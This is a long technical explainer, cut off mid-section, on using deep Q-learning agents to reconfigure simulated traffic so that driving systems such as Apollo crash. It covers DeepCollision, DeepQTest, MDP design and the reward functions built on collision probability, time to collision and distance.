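# Deep Q-learning agents that configure simulated traffic to make driving systems crash, and the problem of rewarding them well

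## Testing a driving system with an agent that learns to make it crash

A common way to test automated driving software is to run it in a simulator and change the simulated car's surroundings until the software makes a mistake. In recent years, several research groups have had a second program make these changes and learn from experience which ones lead to crashes.

DeepCollision is a program that changes a simulated car's surroundings to make the car crash. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions*, online since February 2022. Every few seconds, the program makes one change, records what the car does and picks the next change. In one run, a car was keeping its lane at midday in a digital copy of San Francisco, with a pedestrian standing ahead. DeepCollision changed the time to eight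 in the evening, and the car hit the pedestrian in the dark. In other runs, it placed a truck beside the car, or brought in fog while the car and another vehicle were both changing lanes. In *DeepQTest*, an overlapping team, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), later replayed DeepCollision's crashes while building a successor.

The configuration agent is the program that makes the changes, and each change is a configuration action. The driving system under test is the software that drives the car. A scenario is a short sequence of traffic scenes that includes the car, the other road users, the weather and the signals. In DeepQTest, a scenario lasts three seconds.

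Testers use a learning agent because good driving software seldom fails when nothing disturbs it. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) tested TransFuser, a neural network that had topped the public ranking of driving systems for the CARLA simulator. TransFuser committed no violations on a straight road, a left turn or a right turn under normal conditions. The tester therefore has to find the few disturbances that cause a failure among the many that do not. DeepQTest has 142 configuration actions, so a run with ten changes can unfold in 142¹⁰ ways, or about 3 × 10²¹. At thirty seconds a run, trying them all would take about three quadrillion years. Most of these sequences surely differ in ways that don't affect the car, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

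Each simulation also takes considerable computing time. Giamattei and colleagues compared three test generators on three roads, with twenty repetitions of four hours each, and even this modest experiment took 720 hours of computation.

An older approach is to search for dangerous scenarios. The tester describes a scenario as a list of values, simulates it, scores how close the car came to trouble, and uses an optimisation method such as a genetic algorithm to propose better lists. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* grants that this suits static configurations, such as the shape of the road, but argues that search methods are not designed for a sequence of changes during the run. The argument has some merit, because whether a pedestrian who steps out is dangerous depends on the car's position and speed at that moment, and neither is known when the list is fixed before the run.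 A learning agent can observe the car during the run before choosing each change.

All of this is system-level testing: the complete driving system runs in a simulated or physical environment, and the tester looks for failures of the whole. Model-level testing takes a neural network out of the system and feeds it single inputs, usually images. A tester might darken a photograph, add rain to it and check whether the predicted steering angle changes when it should not. This needs no simulator and finds real errors in the network, but it cannot establish whether those errors matter on the road. The car may correct a bad steering value a fraction of a second later, or the error may feed into later decisions and grow. Some failures do not lie in any one network. Lu and colleagues give an example that no set of test images would expose: an emergency-braking function commands the car to brake, but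 the cruise control, which is trying to match the speed of the vehicle in front, overrides the command.

### The simulator and the driving stack

Besides the agent, a system-level test of this kind needs two large pieces of software, a simulator and a driving stack. The simulator moves vehicles and pedestrians around a virtual town and computes what the car's cameras, radar, GPS and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) would register. The driving stack is the software that would run in a real automated car. It takes in the sensor data, recognises obstacles and traffic lights, plans a path and sends back steering, throttle and braking commands. The simulator applies these commands to the virtual car, and the cycle repeats.

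DeepCollision and DeepQTest both use the LGSVL simulator, also called SVL, which LG's American research laboratory built on the Unity game engine. Both test Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The DeepQTest experiments used version 5.0 in a virtual Lincoln sedan.

The configuration agent is outside this loop and interacts with it through web requests. Ecosyste.ms' *DeepCollision* page, which reproduces the tool's documentation, gives examples. One request loads the San Francisco map and a numbered road, another sets the rain to "Light", and a third fetches the resulting state, including the car's position and speed. DeepCollision has 52 such commands. A run ends when the car reaches its destination or has stood still for too long. DeepQTest also ends the run at the first crash, but DeepCollision lets the car drive on.

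LG suspended active development of the simulator on 1 January 2022, six weeks before the DeepCollision paper appeared online, and promised to keep the accompanying web service running only until the end of that June. The company told the Autoware Foundation (2022), which looks after another open driving stack, that it had moved the engineers to work more strategically important to its business. The source code remains public, but the last release cannot start a simulation without the web service, and users report in a GitHub thread titled *Cloud Service don't work* that the service has stopped. Volunteers have begun a local substitute, *SORA SVL*. Anyone who wants to repeat the DeepCollision experiments on the original set-up now has to get the simulator working first. The experiments of Giamattei and colleagues avoid this problem because they run on CARLA.

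### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through rewards rather than examples of correct choices. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Here the reward is high when the car is in danger, unlike in most applications, where it is high when something goes well.

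The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the third reward in the series is multiplied by 0.81, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A configuration agent needs a fairly high γ because the change that gets a car into difficulty often comes before the crash. For example, a slow vehicle in the next lane is harmless by itself but may leave the car nowhere to go when a pedestrian steps out six seconds later.

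Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, is one method for finding a policy with a high return. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and chooses as well as it can afterwards. Given a good table, choosing is easy: look up the current state and take the action with the highest entry. The table starts with arbitrary values, and the agent corrects one entry after every step:

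Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in that state. The term in brackets is the new estimate of the return minus the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate in each update.

In an invented example, a car approaches a crossing and the agent adds a pedestrian, a choice with a table entry of 0.2. The car brakes late and stops uncomfortably close to the pedestrian, which earns the agent a reward of 0.5. The best entry for the new situation is 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.4, which is 1.2 more than the old entry. The agent adds a tenth of that difference to the old entry, so the updated entry is 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32.

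If the same thing happened again, the entry would rise to 0.428, and after many repetitions it would settle close to 1.4. The steps are small because Apollo does not behave identically every time, and one unusual run should not outweigh many ordinary ones. They are also small because most of the 1.4 comes from the 1.0, which is only an estimate of what the next step is worth. Using this estimate in each update spreads credit for a crash backwards through the table. The last change before the impact gains value first, then the change before it, and so on towards the start of the run.

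### From a table to a network

The table soon becomes too large to fill. MORLOT, the Q-learning tester that Giamattei and colleagues re-examined, describes a traffic situation with 19 variables, among them the positions and speeds of two vehicles and a pedestrian. Dividing each variable into just ten bands would give 10¹⁹ possible states, so an agent could drive for years without encountering the same one twice. Coarser bands make the table smaller but group dangerous situations with harmless ones.

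Deep Q-learning, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. Since similar states produce similar outputs, what the agent learns at one crossing carries over to the next, and the measurements that describe a state no longer need to be grouped into bands. The state can even include images. DeepQTest gives its network a camera picture, a lidar view and measurements of the car's motion. The set of actions must still be finite, because the method compares the values of all actions to find the maximum. A configuration agent of this type therefore picks "light rain" from a list and cannot set the rain's intensity on a continuous scale.

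For each recorded step, training computes a target, which is the reward plus the discounted best value of the next state. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's estimate. This basic procedure tends to be unstable, so DQN adds two techniques to stabilize it.

Two steps taken three seconds apart on the same street look much alike, and a network trained on steps in order would keep fitting itself to the street it had just seen. DQN therefore stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory and trains on batches drawn at random from it. In DeepQTest, the memory holds 6,000 steps and a batch has 64. The agent can also train on each step several times, which is useful because every step takes three seconds of simulation.

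The training target includes the value of the next state. If the network being trained supplied that value, every update to the network would also shift the target. DQN therefore computes targets from a second copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshes this copy only after a set number of updates.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value never tries the others, so it can't correct estimates that are too low. Epsilon-greedy exploration addresses this by having the agent pick a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Lu and colleagues started training DeepQTest at ε = 1, where every action is random. They lowered ε to 0.2 over the first 10,000 observed states and kept it there until training ended at 40,000. With an action every three seconds, training one model took about 33 hours of simulated driving,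 and they trained twelve models.

### Which program learns

DQN has also long been used to teach cars to drive, for instance to follow a lane, and this is easy to confuse with its use in testing. In that work the learner drives the car, and the reward favours safe driving. In DeepCollision and DeepQTest, the learner is the agent that configures the simulation, and Apollo drives the car. Training changes the agent's network over thousands of steps but leaves Apollo unchanged.

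The driving system may contain neural networks, but their training finished before the test began. Apollo uses them for perception, and TransFuser is a neural network from end to end. To the agent, the driving system is part of the environment, and it reacts to fog or a pedestrian in ways the agent can learn to predict. Keeping the system fixed prevents the agent's estimates from becoming outdated and ties every crash to a known version of the software. It also means that the test alone doesn't make any car safer. Engineers still have to work out from the recorded crashes what went wrong.

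### What a crash count leaves out

Crashes are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how much a tester has learned about the driving system. If a truck suddenly appears in the space the car already occupies, any driving system will "fail", so the tester learns nothing about this one. A Q-learning agent rewarded for collisions can still learn to cause this crash, because the update raises the value of whatever preceded the reward, whether or not the driving system could have avoided the collision.

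On one road, which began with a left turn at a T-junction, Lu and colleagues found 147 collision scenarios in twenty runs of DeepCollision, but only two met their rules for realism. On another road, 13 of 22 did, so the share of realistic collisions depends heavily on where the car is driving. Lu and colleagues wrote the rules for the tool they were proposing as a replacement for DeepCollision. A more lenient judge might have passed a few more scenarios, but only a very lenient one would have passed the other 145. The total of 147 is inflated because DeepCollision lets the car drive on after an impact, so a single run can contribute several crashes.

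The number of collisions counted depends on how they are detected. Giamattei and colleagues ran a left-turn scenario with a tester that picks its changes at random, and used two methods to decide whether the car had hit the vehicle in front. The simulator's collision sensors registered an average of 9.2 collisions. When the software instead required the computed distance between the two vehicles to reach zero, the average was 0, because in most of the impacts the sensors registered, the distance came close to zero without reaching it.

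## The configuration problem as a Markov decision process

Before a configuration agent can learn, its designers must decide what it observes, what it may change, how long it waits between changes and when a run ends. These decisions limit which crashes the agent can find, whatever the reward. Researchers express them as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward.

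Lu and colleagues define the problem this way for DeepQTest. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent drives one vehicle instead of editing the whole scene, replaces the discount factor in the list with a distribution of starting states and defines the return as a plain sum of rewards. The sum stays bounded because a run has at most 30 steps. The other parts of the model do not depend on the exact formula for the reward.

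### Describing the traffic to the agent

In the sample code that Lu and colleagues published with DeepCollision, the agent's state consists of twelve numbers: three coordinates for the car's position, three angles for its orientation, its speed, the levels of rain, fog and wetness, the time of day and the traffic signal. In the DeepQTest paper, they write that DeepCollision's state has eight parameters, probably because they count position and orientation as one parameter each.

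The list has no entries for other vehicles or pedestrians. If the agent adds a pedestrian at one step, the next state doesn't include the pedestrian's position, and the only sign that there is a pedestrian would be a drop in the car's speed, if the car happened to slow down. The agent can still learn which changes tend to be rewarded at a given place, speed and level of fog. But the place is a set of map coordinates, so much of what the agent learns probably applies only to the road it trained on.

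DeepQTest's state has about 1.5 million numbers, compared with DeepCollision's twelve. It has three parts. The first is the picture from the front camera, which the program crops and shrinks from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 376 × 160. The second is a view from above, built from the lidar's measurements. It covers a square with sides of 30 metres, divided into 300 × 300 cells that are each ten centimetres wide. Each cell holds 15 numbers that record how high the measured points lie, how densely they cluster and how strongly the highest one reflects. The third part is a set of measurements of the car's own motion, such as speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

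Simula-COMPLEX's *Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning-based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, the page that accompanies DeepQTest's code, defends this on the ground that a single type of data cannot capture everything in a traffic environment. That seems right, since the camera can pick up lane markings, signals and fog, while the lidar gives distances. It is harder to say how much the richer state helps. DeepQTest also changed the actions, the treatment of weather and the rule for ending a run, so comparing the two tools cannot isolate the effect of the state.

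### What the agent may change

Each of DeepQTest's 142 actions is one request to the simulator. In an example from Simula-COMPLEX, the request makes a pedestrian cross the road, with the direction set to "right". Other requests place a traffic cone, change a traffic light, or damage a stretch of road. Requests can also add a vehicle of one of six types, from a hatchback to a school bus, and have it keep its lane or switch to another.

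DeepCollision has fewer than the 52 configuration actions that its usual description suggests. Lu and colleagues compare its 52 requests with DeepQTest's 142, but according to DeepCollision's documentation, some of the 52 only read the state.

Unlike DeepQTest's agent, DeepCollision's can also add rain or fog and change the time of day. Lu and colleagues thought it too hard to generate weather that changes realistically, so DeepQTest's simulator replays historical records for San Francisco from an online database. They used a day of heavy rain and a clear day, each at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and trained a separate model for each combination of these four conditions and three rewards. DeepQTest's agent could not have produced the DeepCollision crash in which midday turned into night before the car hit a pedestrian.

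DQN needs a finite list of actions, and Lu and colleagues also wanted a short one, since each additional action increases the computation needed for training. Because each combination of properties is a separate action, six vehicle types, four manoeuvres and five starting positions would give 120 actions, almost as many as DeepQTest has in total. They therefore restricted most properties to a few permitted values. If a crash requires a pedestrian to start half a metre further left than any listed action allows, the agent cannot find it, however long it trains.

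Other learning methods permit continuous values. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) used an actor-critic method, in which one network proposes an action and another estimates its value, so the agent doesn't have to compare every possible action. The paper tested Apollo in the LGSVL simulator on a digital copy of an avenue in Sunnyvale, California. At every step, the agent could set rain, fog and wetness anywhere between 0 and 1, and change the time of day and the position and speed of one other vehicle. It learned to raise the fog to 1, at which point Apollo could no longer read the traffic light and stopped driving.

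The agent chose a value at the end of the scale, so the finer control did not produce a subtler test here. It is also doubtful that the agent found a fault. Cho and Behl call Apollo's decision to stay put logically correct, though they add that other vehicles might hit a car that stops suddenly in traffic.

### Between one action and the next

The transition probabilities describe how the simulator and the driving system together respond to an action. For example, when the agent sends a pedestrian into the road, the simulator moves the pedestrian and computes the sensor readings, Apollo detects an obstacle and brakes, and the simulator calculates where the car stops. The MDP treats this exchange as one random draw of the next state. Nobody could write down the probabilities for a system as large as Apollo, but the agent doesn't need them. It only needs to try actions and record what follows.

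In DeepQTest, the simulation runs for three seconds after each action. The car covers 36 metres in that time at 12 metres per second, the speed above which Lu and colleagues class it as fast. Apollo can revise its plan repeatedly during those three seconds, but the agent cannot act again until they end.

A shorter interval would let the agent time its changes more precisely but make the rewards harder to interpret. If the agent adds a pedestrian who needs five seconds to cross a street and makes its next change three seconds later, the pedestrian is still crossing. If the car then hits the pedestrian, the reward goes to the later action, even if that action only placed a traffic cone on the far side of the road. Q-learning can pass some of the credit back to the earlier action, but this takes many repetitions, and more as the steps get shorter.

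A longer interval lets more of an action's effect fall within its own step but allows fewer actions. A car driving a kilometre at 12 metres per second without stopping takes 83 seconds, enough for about 28 actions at three-second intervals or 14 at six-second intervals. No single interval suits every road. Lu and colleagues trained four DeepCollision models and recommended intervals according to road structure.

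### A training run, step by step

Each run begins with a series of set-up requests. In Simula-COMPLEX's sample code, these requests load the map and a starting point, set the date and hour, fetch the weather for that date, connect the simulator to Apollo, switch on Apollo's modules and give the car a destination. The car sets off, and the agent receives its first state.

DeepQTest's neural network processes the state's camera picture, lidar view and motion measurements in separate branches, then joins the results. It outputs 142 values, one per action. Suppose the crossing pedestrian has the highest value and the agent takes that action. The agent sends the request to the simulator, which continues for three seconds while the program repeatedly measures the car's distance from other objects and how abruptly its acceleration changes. The reward depends on the worst moment in those three seconds.

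The agent then receives the next state, stores the completed step in its replay memory and updates the network on a random batch of stored steps. DeepCollision trains in the same way.

Both tools start updating the network only once the replay memory is full. DeepQTest's memory holds 6,000 steps, which take five hours of simulated driving to fill. If ε, the share of random choices, falls linearly, it has dropped to 0.52 by the first update. Almost half of the agent's choices then come from an untrained network, which may pick the same few actions repeatedly instead of varying them as random choice would. The early hours of exploration are therefore probably less varied than you would expect from the settings.

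Once training is under way, each new step replaces the oldest one in memory. A step stays there for the next 6,000 steps, so if the agent draws one batch of 64 per step, it trains on each step about 64 times on average. A larger memory would preserve more variety, but the images take up a lot of space. At four bytes per number, 6,000 states would take about 37 gigabytes, and the machines in the experiments had 32 gigabytes of main memory, so Lu and colleagues presumably stored the states more compactly.

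DeepQTest trained its agent on road segments of one to two kilometres because runs on long routes took too long. A successful agent would also have had little experience of the rest of a long route, since each run ends at the first crash and the agent caused crashes earlier in the drive as it improved.

For the final tests, Lu and colleagues lowered ε to 0.05. They left one choice in twenty random, hoping to reduce overfitting. A run of 28 actions would include one or two random ones on average, so even the trained agent's crashes may be partly due to chance.

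### Ending a run at the first crash

When a run ends, no further rewards follow, so the training target for the last step is simply its reward. In DeepQTest, a crash ends the run, and the agent loses any rewards it might have collected on the rest of the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 5 for a crash and 1 for a near miss. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten near misses in a row are worth about 6.5. An agent that can arrange them reliably will learn to keep the car in danger without ever hitting it, even though the tester wants crashes. DeepQTest's rewards for time and distance counteract this by rising steeply as the gap closes, but whether they rise enough depends on the values used.

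DeepCollision lets the car drive on after a crash, so the agent loses no later rewards by causing one. The run can also expose weaknesses further along the road. But the next state may show the car wedged against a truck and facing the wrong way, and the agent keeps learning from what happens there. A second impact with the same truck can earn another reward, so the agent may learn to prefer crashes that leave the car where something will hit it again. These crashes reveal little more about Apollo than single crashes do.

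Both simulations stop a run once the car has stood still for too long. Otherwise, an agent that blocked the road completely could keep a run going for hours.

### What the state leaves out

Q-learning relies on the assumption that gives the Markov decision process its name. The probability of the next state may depend on the current state and action, but once these are known, the earlier history must make no difference:

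P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀)

The state has to contain everything from the past that still affects what happens next. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes states from observations because the word "state" implies that the agent has access to all the variables of the environment. By that standard, the "states" in DeepCollision and DeepQTest are observations, and the problem is partially observable.

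Some of the missing information is inside Apollo. According to Cho and Behl, Apollo's planner plots points along the road and calculates when and how fast the car should pass each one. The control module follows this plan, partly with a controller that corrects for the sum of past errors. Driving software also commonly tracks each obstacle over time to estimate where it is heading. None of this appears in a camera image or a speed reading until the car acts on it.

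The agent can receive the same observation in two runs that may end differently. For example, a car might approach a crossing at the same speed in both, with a pedestrian standing at the kerb. In the first run, the pedestrian has been there for several seconds, and Apollo has just planned to slow down. In the second, the agent has only just placed the pedestrian, and Apollo still plans to continue at full speed. If the pedestrian now steps out, the car may stop in the first run and crash in the second.

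The agent's estimate will be an average of the two cases, weighted by how often it meets each. Suppose a crash gives a reward of 1, and sending the pedestrian out causes a crash with probability 0.1 when Apollo has planned to slow down and 0.9 when it has not. If both cases are equally common, the estimate settles at 0.5. If another action is worth 0.4 in either case, the agent will always send the pedestrian out, although the other action would be better whenever Apollo has planned to slow down. If the agent's behaviour later changes so that it meets the unprepared Apollo only one time in ten, the estimate falls to 0.18, even though Apollo itself has not changed. The agent then always takes the other action, even in the rare cases where sending the pedestrian out would very likely cause a crash.

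The simulator also has hidden variables. In DeepQTest, a traffic light stays green for 30 seconds, and an image of it looks the same in the first second as in the last. A single lidar view shows the positions of nearby vehicles but not their speeds. DeepCollision's twelve numbers omit the vehicles.

Hidden memory also makes it difficult to return to an earlier situation. For one comparison, Lu and colleagues built a tester that tries every action from the same starting point, restores the environment after each trial and keeps the best action. To make the trials equal, the tester has to restore Apollo's plan and tracked obstacles as well as the positions of the cars. Otherwise, Apollo still has state left over from earlier trials when the tester tries later actions.

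### A network with memory

DeepQTest's network includes a possible remedy, a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer that processes the combined data from the camera, lidar and motion branches. An LSTM is a recurrent layer, so it can carry information from one step to the next, and adjustable gates control what it keeps and discards. If it receives consecutive states, it can in principle estimate another vehicle's speed from two positions, keep track of a pedestrian who has moved out of the camera's view, or learn how long a light has been green.

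However, the layer can only use information that appears in the observations. If Apollo has changed its plan but the car hasn't yet reacted, the history doesn't show the change. The layer may still learn that Apollo is more likely to have accounted for a pedestrian who has been visible for some time, which is a useful guess but doesn't reveal the plan. With three seconds between observations, the history also misses many short events.

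Lu and colleagues describe drawing individual steps uniformly from the replay memory. If DeepQTest's LSTM layer receives each step alone, its own memory starts empty every time and it cannot learn what to carry forward. The usual solution is to store and draw short sequences of consecutive steps. Unless the DeepQTest code does this, the LSTM probably adds little over an ordinary layer.

These defects make the agent less efficient, but its crashes are still valid because each one occurred in the simulator. The defects also mean that the learned values are less accurate than the mathematics implies, and that repeating the same actions may not reproduce the same crash.

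### Editing the scene or driving one car

In DeepCollision and DeepQTest, a single agent controls everything around the car. It can add a bus in one place and a pedestrian in another, which no real road user could do. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* criticises DeepCollision and the Q-learning tester MORLOT for this central control. Real drivers act independently, and the paper argues that a central controller can make vehicles behave in unrealistic or even impossible ways.

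Its alternative is to train one adversarial vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway. The vehicle starts in front of the car under test and has five actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, accelerate, slow down or do nothing. The agent picks one every second, and lower-level controllers turn it into steering and throttle commands five times a second. The vehicle cannot appear out of nowhere or jump sideways, because every manoeuvre passes through these controllers. The run ends if the tested car overtakes, because the adversary could otherwise learn to ram it from behind, which the tested car could not avoid.

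This set-up also comes closer to a true MDP. The observation consists of eight numbers giving the position and velocity of both vehicles. The tested system is a small reinforcement-learning driver that picks a manoeuvre from the current observation, so it has no long-range plan that the observation could leave out. That simplicity makes the study less informative about a system like Apollo, which it did not test.

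Accident records give some support to concentrating on other vehicles. The study cites research that attributes more than 80% of accidents involving automated cars in California to manoeuvres by other vehicles. But a single adversarial vehicle cannot make it dark or send a pedestrian into the road, so it will miss failures that depend on either. It also cannot test how a car copes when two independent road users get in its way at once.

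Restricting the agent to one vehicle does not guarantee plausible behaviour either. In another experiment, Cho and Behl let the agent control only the speed of one car along a fixed path, and allowed negative speeds. The agent learned to wait until Apollo had come up behind the car and then reverse into it. Limits on vehicle dynamics would not necessarily have prevented this, because real cars can reverse. The highway study avoids the problem by setting a minimum speed of 20 metres per second.

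The actions available to the agent for each vehicle therefore matter more than the number of vehicles it controls. If the vehicles had to enter from a distance and drive under ordinary controllers, a central agent could create complicated traffic without making anything appear beside the car. It could still coordinate the vehicles more closely than real drivers would, and a tester who wanted to prevent that would have to give each vehicle its own agent.

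## Rewards for causing a collision: probability, time and distance

The simplest reward for a configuration agent is 1 when the car crashes and 0 at every other step. This reverses the sign of a reward common in research on cars that learn to drive. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalising collisions and giving zero otherwise as the simplest way to make such a car value safety.

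Researchers call a reward given only for collisions sparse, because nearly every step returns zero, and agents learn slowly from it. Until the first crash, the network learns only that every action is worth 0, so it has no reason to prefer adding a crossing pedestrian to adding a traffic cone. Even after that, credit for the crash spreads back to earlier actions slowly. A run in which the car missed a pedestrian by ten centimetres earns the same reward as one in which it encountered nobody.

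The replay memory makes the signal even sparser. If one step in a hundred ends in a crash, a memory of 6,000 steps holds about 60 crash steps, and a random batch of 64 contains none of them slightly more than half the time.

### When the value of an action is a probability

In return, the sparse reward has a clear meaning. If the discount factor is 1 and the run ends at the first crash, the return is 1 for a run with a crash and 0 for a run without one. The average of such a quantity is the probability of the event, and a Q-value is an average return. So for an agent that keeps to a fixed policy after its next action,

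Q(s, a) = P(the car crashes before the run ends | s, a)

Q(s, a) is the highest crash probability the agent can achieve if it takes action a in state s. Suppose an action causes a crash immediately with probability 0.2, and if it doesn't, the best remaining option causes one with probability 0.5. The action's value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If a crash earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, an action's value equals the probability of a crash only when future rewards are not discounted and the episode ends at the first crash. With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash that is sure to happen on the fifth step has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, the same as a 66% chance of an immediate crash. If the car drives on after a crash, as in DeepCollision, the rewards add up and the undiscounted value is the expected number of crashes, which can exceed 1.

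This reading also explains much of the trouble with rewarding collisions. An action that makes a crash certain, such as putting a truck where the car is about to be, has a value of 1, the highest possible. An action that exposes a planning error in Apollo but leads to a crash in only one run out of three has a value of 0.33. The agent is therefore right to choose the truck under this reward, and better training would only make it do so more consistently.

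### DeepCollision's collision probability

DeepCollision bases its agent's reward on risk. In their abstract, Lu and colleagues say they construct the reward from a safety measure, "collision probability". The documentation they published with the code mentions a "reward calculator", which computes a reward from the observed states after each action. Neither text gives the formula, so it is unclear from them whether "collision probability" is an actual probability or a safety distance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

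Suppose a tester calculates that the car needs 20 metres of clear road at its current speed, and scores the danger as the fraction of that distance that is missing. An obstacle 5 metres away gives a score of 0.75. The score rises with the danger, but it need not equal the probability of a crash, because Apollo might stop in time in nearly all such situations.

A tester can check whether a score is a probability by collecting all the moments when it was about 0.75 and counting how many led to a crash. The score is calibrated if roughly three quarters did and the other score levels also match their crash rates. The tester must also specify the time period, because a crash within one second and a crash before the end of the drive have very different probabilities.

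An agent can learn something from an uncalibrated score if higher scores usually indicate greater danger. But the agent maximises a discounted sum of scores, so their size matters as well as their order. For example, two steps that score 0.6 each add up to more than one step that scores 1, unless the agent heavily discounts later rewards.

Calibrating the probability would not remove this problem. Suppose the reward is the true probability of a crash within the next five seconds, and the agent acts every three seconds. The five-second windows overlap, so the agent can be rewarded twice for the same possible crash, and the sum of its rewards is no longer a probability. With the plain reward, the probability appears in the Q-value, which the agent compares across actions when it chooses one.

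### Estimates that researchers can check

Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, also treat the probability of a collision as a value. Their system, CollisionPro, estimates how likely a simulated car is to crash within each of several periods, such as one second, two seconds and so on up to five. It learns from the sum of undiscounted rewards up to the end of each period.

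CollisionPro needs its estimates for shorter periods to learn those for longer ones. To learn the five-second estimate, it combines the outcome of the next second with the next state's four-second estimate. It does not use the next state's five-second estimate, as Q-learning would, because that extends to six seconds from now. If the car does not crash in the next second and the next state's four-second estimate is 0.3, the target for the current five-second estimate is 0.3. The four-second estimate relies on the three-second one in the same way, and the shortest learns only from whether the car crashed. Training also penalises estimates outside 0 to 1, and any estimate that makes a crash less likely within a longer period than within a shorter one.

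To collect training data, Steinecker and colleagues ran 2,000 drives of up to five minutes in the CARLA simulator. They put 30 vehicles and 30 pedestrians in the town, made the other drivers speed and ignore traffic lights, and had the car itself exceed the speed limit by 25%. This produced 744 collisions, but most recorded steps were unrelated to a collision. They therefore sampled collision-related steps at ten times the rate of the others and gave each a tenth of the weight, so that the oversampling would not inflate the probabilities. A configuration agent with a sparse reward could use the same technique, whereas DeepQTest samples its steps uniformly.

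Steinecker and colleagues measure accuracy by squaring the difference between each estimate and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0. This error is useful for comparing estimators on the same drives but is a weaker measure of calibration, because even a perfect estimate has an average squared error of 0.25 when the true probability is 0.5. They also use the signed difference, which shows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, though errors in opposite directions can cancel. They report reliable predictions for collisions that the network had not seen before.

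*Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn collision risk from ordinary driving. A surrogate safety measure is a quantity, such as time to collision, used in place of crash counts when crashes are too rare to count. Jiao and colleagues argue that some existing methods require people to label rare risky moments by hand, some cope badly with changing circumstances, and others work only in the scenarios they were designed for.

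Steinecker and colleagues suggest using their estimates for warnings, analysis and training safer drivers. Using such an estimate to reward a configuration agent would be riskier, because the probabilities hold for the kind of traffic in the training data and the agent is meant to create unusual traffic. The reward would also push the agent toward situations where the estimate is wrongly high. A tester would have to check the estimates again on the agent's own runs, probably more than once as the agent improved.

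### Early rewards for getting close

A dense reward varies from step to step, so the agent can learn from runs without a crash. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, used an early dense reward to train a car to ram another in the racing simulator TORCS. At every step, the attacking car lost points equal to its distance from the target, so it could learn to close in before it had hit anything. It gained 200 points if the two collided.

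Behzadan and Munir tried this against Olethros, a bot that plans ahead using a model of the car, and against a driver trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over 100 runs, the adversary needed 470 training episodes and 22 seconds to hit Olethros, compared with 890 episodes and 51 seconds for the learned driver. Both measures support their conclusion that the learned driver is more resilient to direct collisions in this setting.

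Behzadan and Munir's third measure, the adversary's best return, is harder to interpret. It was 13,900 against Olethros and 15,400 against the learned driver. Since distance can only reduce the total, the adversary must have collected the 200-point collision reward at least 70 times per run in the first case and 77 in the second. The runs evidently continued after the first contact, and the adversary may have kept pushing the other car. Behzadan and Munir take the higher return as a sign that the learned driver is less robust, but it might only show that the two cars stayed together longer.

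Another proposed reward, which was not tried in the experiment, gives the adversary points when the tested car hits something else and takes points away when the adversary itself is in a collision. Ramming would no longer be the obvious strategy, and the adversary would have to provoke the tested car into making a mistake.

Cho and Behl replaced distance with time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds left before two road users collide if they continue as predicted. Their agent receives 100 for a collision and 1/TTC at any other step. They calculate TTC by dividing the distance between the two cars by the absolute difference between their speeds. If the cars are 20 metres apart and their speeds differ by 10 metres per second, TTC is 2 seconds and the reward is 0.5.

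The formula does not account for whether the cars are approaching each other, so the agent can earn as much for a car that has just passed Apollo and is pulling away as for one coming towards it. If the speeds have no direction, two cars approaching head-on at the same speed have a speed difference of zero, and the agent earns nothing just before they meet. Cho and Behl also admit that the 100 "was chosen ineptly".

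### DeepQTest's rewards for time, distance and jerk

For DeepQTest, Lu and colleagues designed three rewards. The first uses TTC. After every configuration action, the program repeatedly predicts where the car's path will meet that of each moving obstacle and how long this will take. It keeps the smallest value from the three seconds. If that value is at most 7 seconds, the reward is

R = −ln [ n(TTC) / n(7) ]

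and if it is more than 7 seconds, the reward is −1. The function n(x) = (x − min) / (max − min) rescales a measurement to lie between 0 and 1. If the minimum is 0, the maximum cancels and the formula becomes −ln(TTC/7). A TTC of 3.5 seconds then gives a reward of 0.69, and 0.7 seconds gives 2.30. Each halving adds 0.69, so the reward has no upper limit as TTC approaches zero.

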